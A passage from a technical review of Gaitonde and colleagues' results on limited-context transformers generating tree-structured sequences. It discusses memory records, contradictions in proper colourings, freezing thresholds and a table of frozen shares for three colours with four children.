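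Models without memory had contexts of 16 to 2,048 symbols, so even the longest covered less than a quarter of a sequence. Each model generated at least 1,000 sequences. With shorter contexts, the variance and kurtosis moved away from the true values and towards the theoretical predictions. Models with memory stayed close to the true values even with a context of 64.

This is good evidence for the assumption about trained transformers, because these models did not follow the block procedure. They generated one symbol at a time from a sliding window, and the punctuation marked their position in the tree, whereas in the theory each ancestor's height is drawn at random. Gaitonde and colleagues expect the theorems to hold for symbol-by-symbol generation too, but have not proved it. The experiment also covers only one noise level, so it does not test how the slope ln(dρ²) changes with ρ, or what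 happens below the threshold.

The results for models with memory should be read more cautiously, because their training sequences included the correct memory contents at regular intervals, computed from the values of the inner nodes. In this setting, each memory record takes 18 symbols: eight values, eight positions, and a marker at either end. These models therefore saw hidden values during training that the other models could only infer from the leaves. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to use and update such records, but not that it would develop them when trained on the leaves alone.

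### Contradictory colourings

With proper colourings, a short context can make the sequence impossible instead of merely unlikely. Gaitonde and colleagues prove this for the block generator when

d > q(ln q + ln ln q + 1 + o(1)),

which is the range where deep leaves usually fix, or freeze, the root's colour. For any context depth w < h, the probability that some proper colouring of the tree fits the generated leaves tends to zero as q grows.

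The argument concerns one node whose d children are the tops of consecutive blocks. In a true colouring, none of these children has the parent's colour, but the generator has access only to the preceding block, which rules out only one colour for the parent. Whatever that block contains, the top of the next one takes each colour with probability at least (q − 2)/(q − 1)², which is close to 1/q. *Reconstruction of Random Colourings* (Sly, 2008) showed that for large q each top is frozen with probability at least 1 − 1/ln q. By the coupon collector's argument, d blocks are then enough for all q colours to appear on frozen children, which leaves no colour for the parent.

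The probability of a valid sequence is at most about 1/ln q, a bound that falls below 1% only when q exceeds 10⁴³. Actual failure rates can be much higher than this bound guarantees, because the proof considers failure at only one node and many nodes can fail in a long sequence.

Gaitonde and colleagues doubt that the result extends below the freezing point, where the probability that a node is frozen falls doubly exponentially with its height. But recovery of the root does extend below that point. Sly and Zhang (2016) proved in *Reconstruction of colourings without freezing* that for every large q there is a range of d, of width proportional to q, where the leaves carry lasting information about the root without fixing its colour. In that range, a moderate context may be enough to avoid contradictions, even if the colours still have the wrong long-range statistics.

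### Three colours and four children

The colouring experiment used d = 4, h = 6 and q = 3, which gives 4,096 leaves. Models with short contexts and no memory almost never produced a valid sequence, while models with memory almost always did. Gaitonde and colleagues describe this setting as in the frozen regime, but that is true only of shallow trees.

For three colours λ = −1/2, so dλ² is exactly 1 and the experiment sits on the Kesten–Stigum threshold. If a share x of the children are frozen, the share of frozen parents is

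1 − 2(1 − x/2)⁴ + (1 − x)⁴,

since a parent is frozen when both of the other colours appear on frozen children. Starting from x = 1 at the leaves, this gives the following values.

| Height of the node | Frozen share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 69.2% |
| 6 | 59.2% |
| 8 | 47.3% |
| 10 | 30.7% |
| 12 | 10.1% |
| 14 | 0.2% |

With four children per node, most roots are still frozen at the experiment's height of 6, but the share of frozen roots tends to zero as depth increases. Sly and Zhang's definition of freezing requires this share to stay above some fixed positive number at every depth, so four children are too few. With five children, the share settles at about 90%.

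Work on random graphs in which every node has five neighbours is consistent with this. Such graphs look locally like this tree. In *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs*, Zdeborová and Krząkała (2007) weight clusters of similar colourings by their size raised to a power m, where m = 1 corresponds to the broadcast process. For three colours, they find clusters with frozen nodes only up to m = 0.12. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) calls the case "exactly critical".

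Sly proved his freezing condition only for large q, so the asymptotic formula cannot determine whether four children are enough for freezing with three colours. In an appendix, Gaitonde and colleagues restate the condition without the +1 term. At q = 3, the formula gives 3.6 children without this term and 6.6 with it, so four children satisfy only the shortened version.

The failures in the experiment have a simpler explanation. For the block generator with w = 2, slightly fewer than one in five families of four blocks contain frozen tops of all three colours. A sequence has 64 such families, so only a few sequences in a million would avoid a contradiction. With w = 5 there is just one family, which produces a contradiction about 10% of the time, so about 90% of the sequences would be valid. Gaitonde and colleagues instead use the theorem's limiting value, zero, as their prediction for this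 experiment.

In deeper trees, four and five children require very different context lengths. With five children, the chance of a contradiction within a family does not vanish as w grows, so the context has to remain a fixed fraction of the sequence. With four children, once the frozen share x is small, each further generation reduces it to about 3x². The chance of a contradiction then falls doubly exponentially with w, while the number of families grows only exponentially with h. A context depth slightly above log₂ h is therefore enough to make almost every sequence valid, and the context length grows only as the square of log N.
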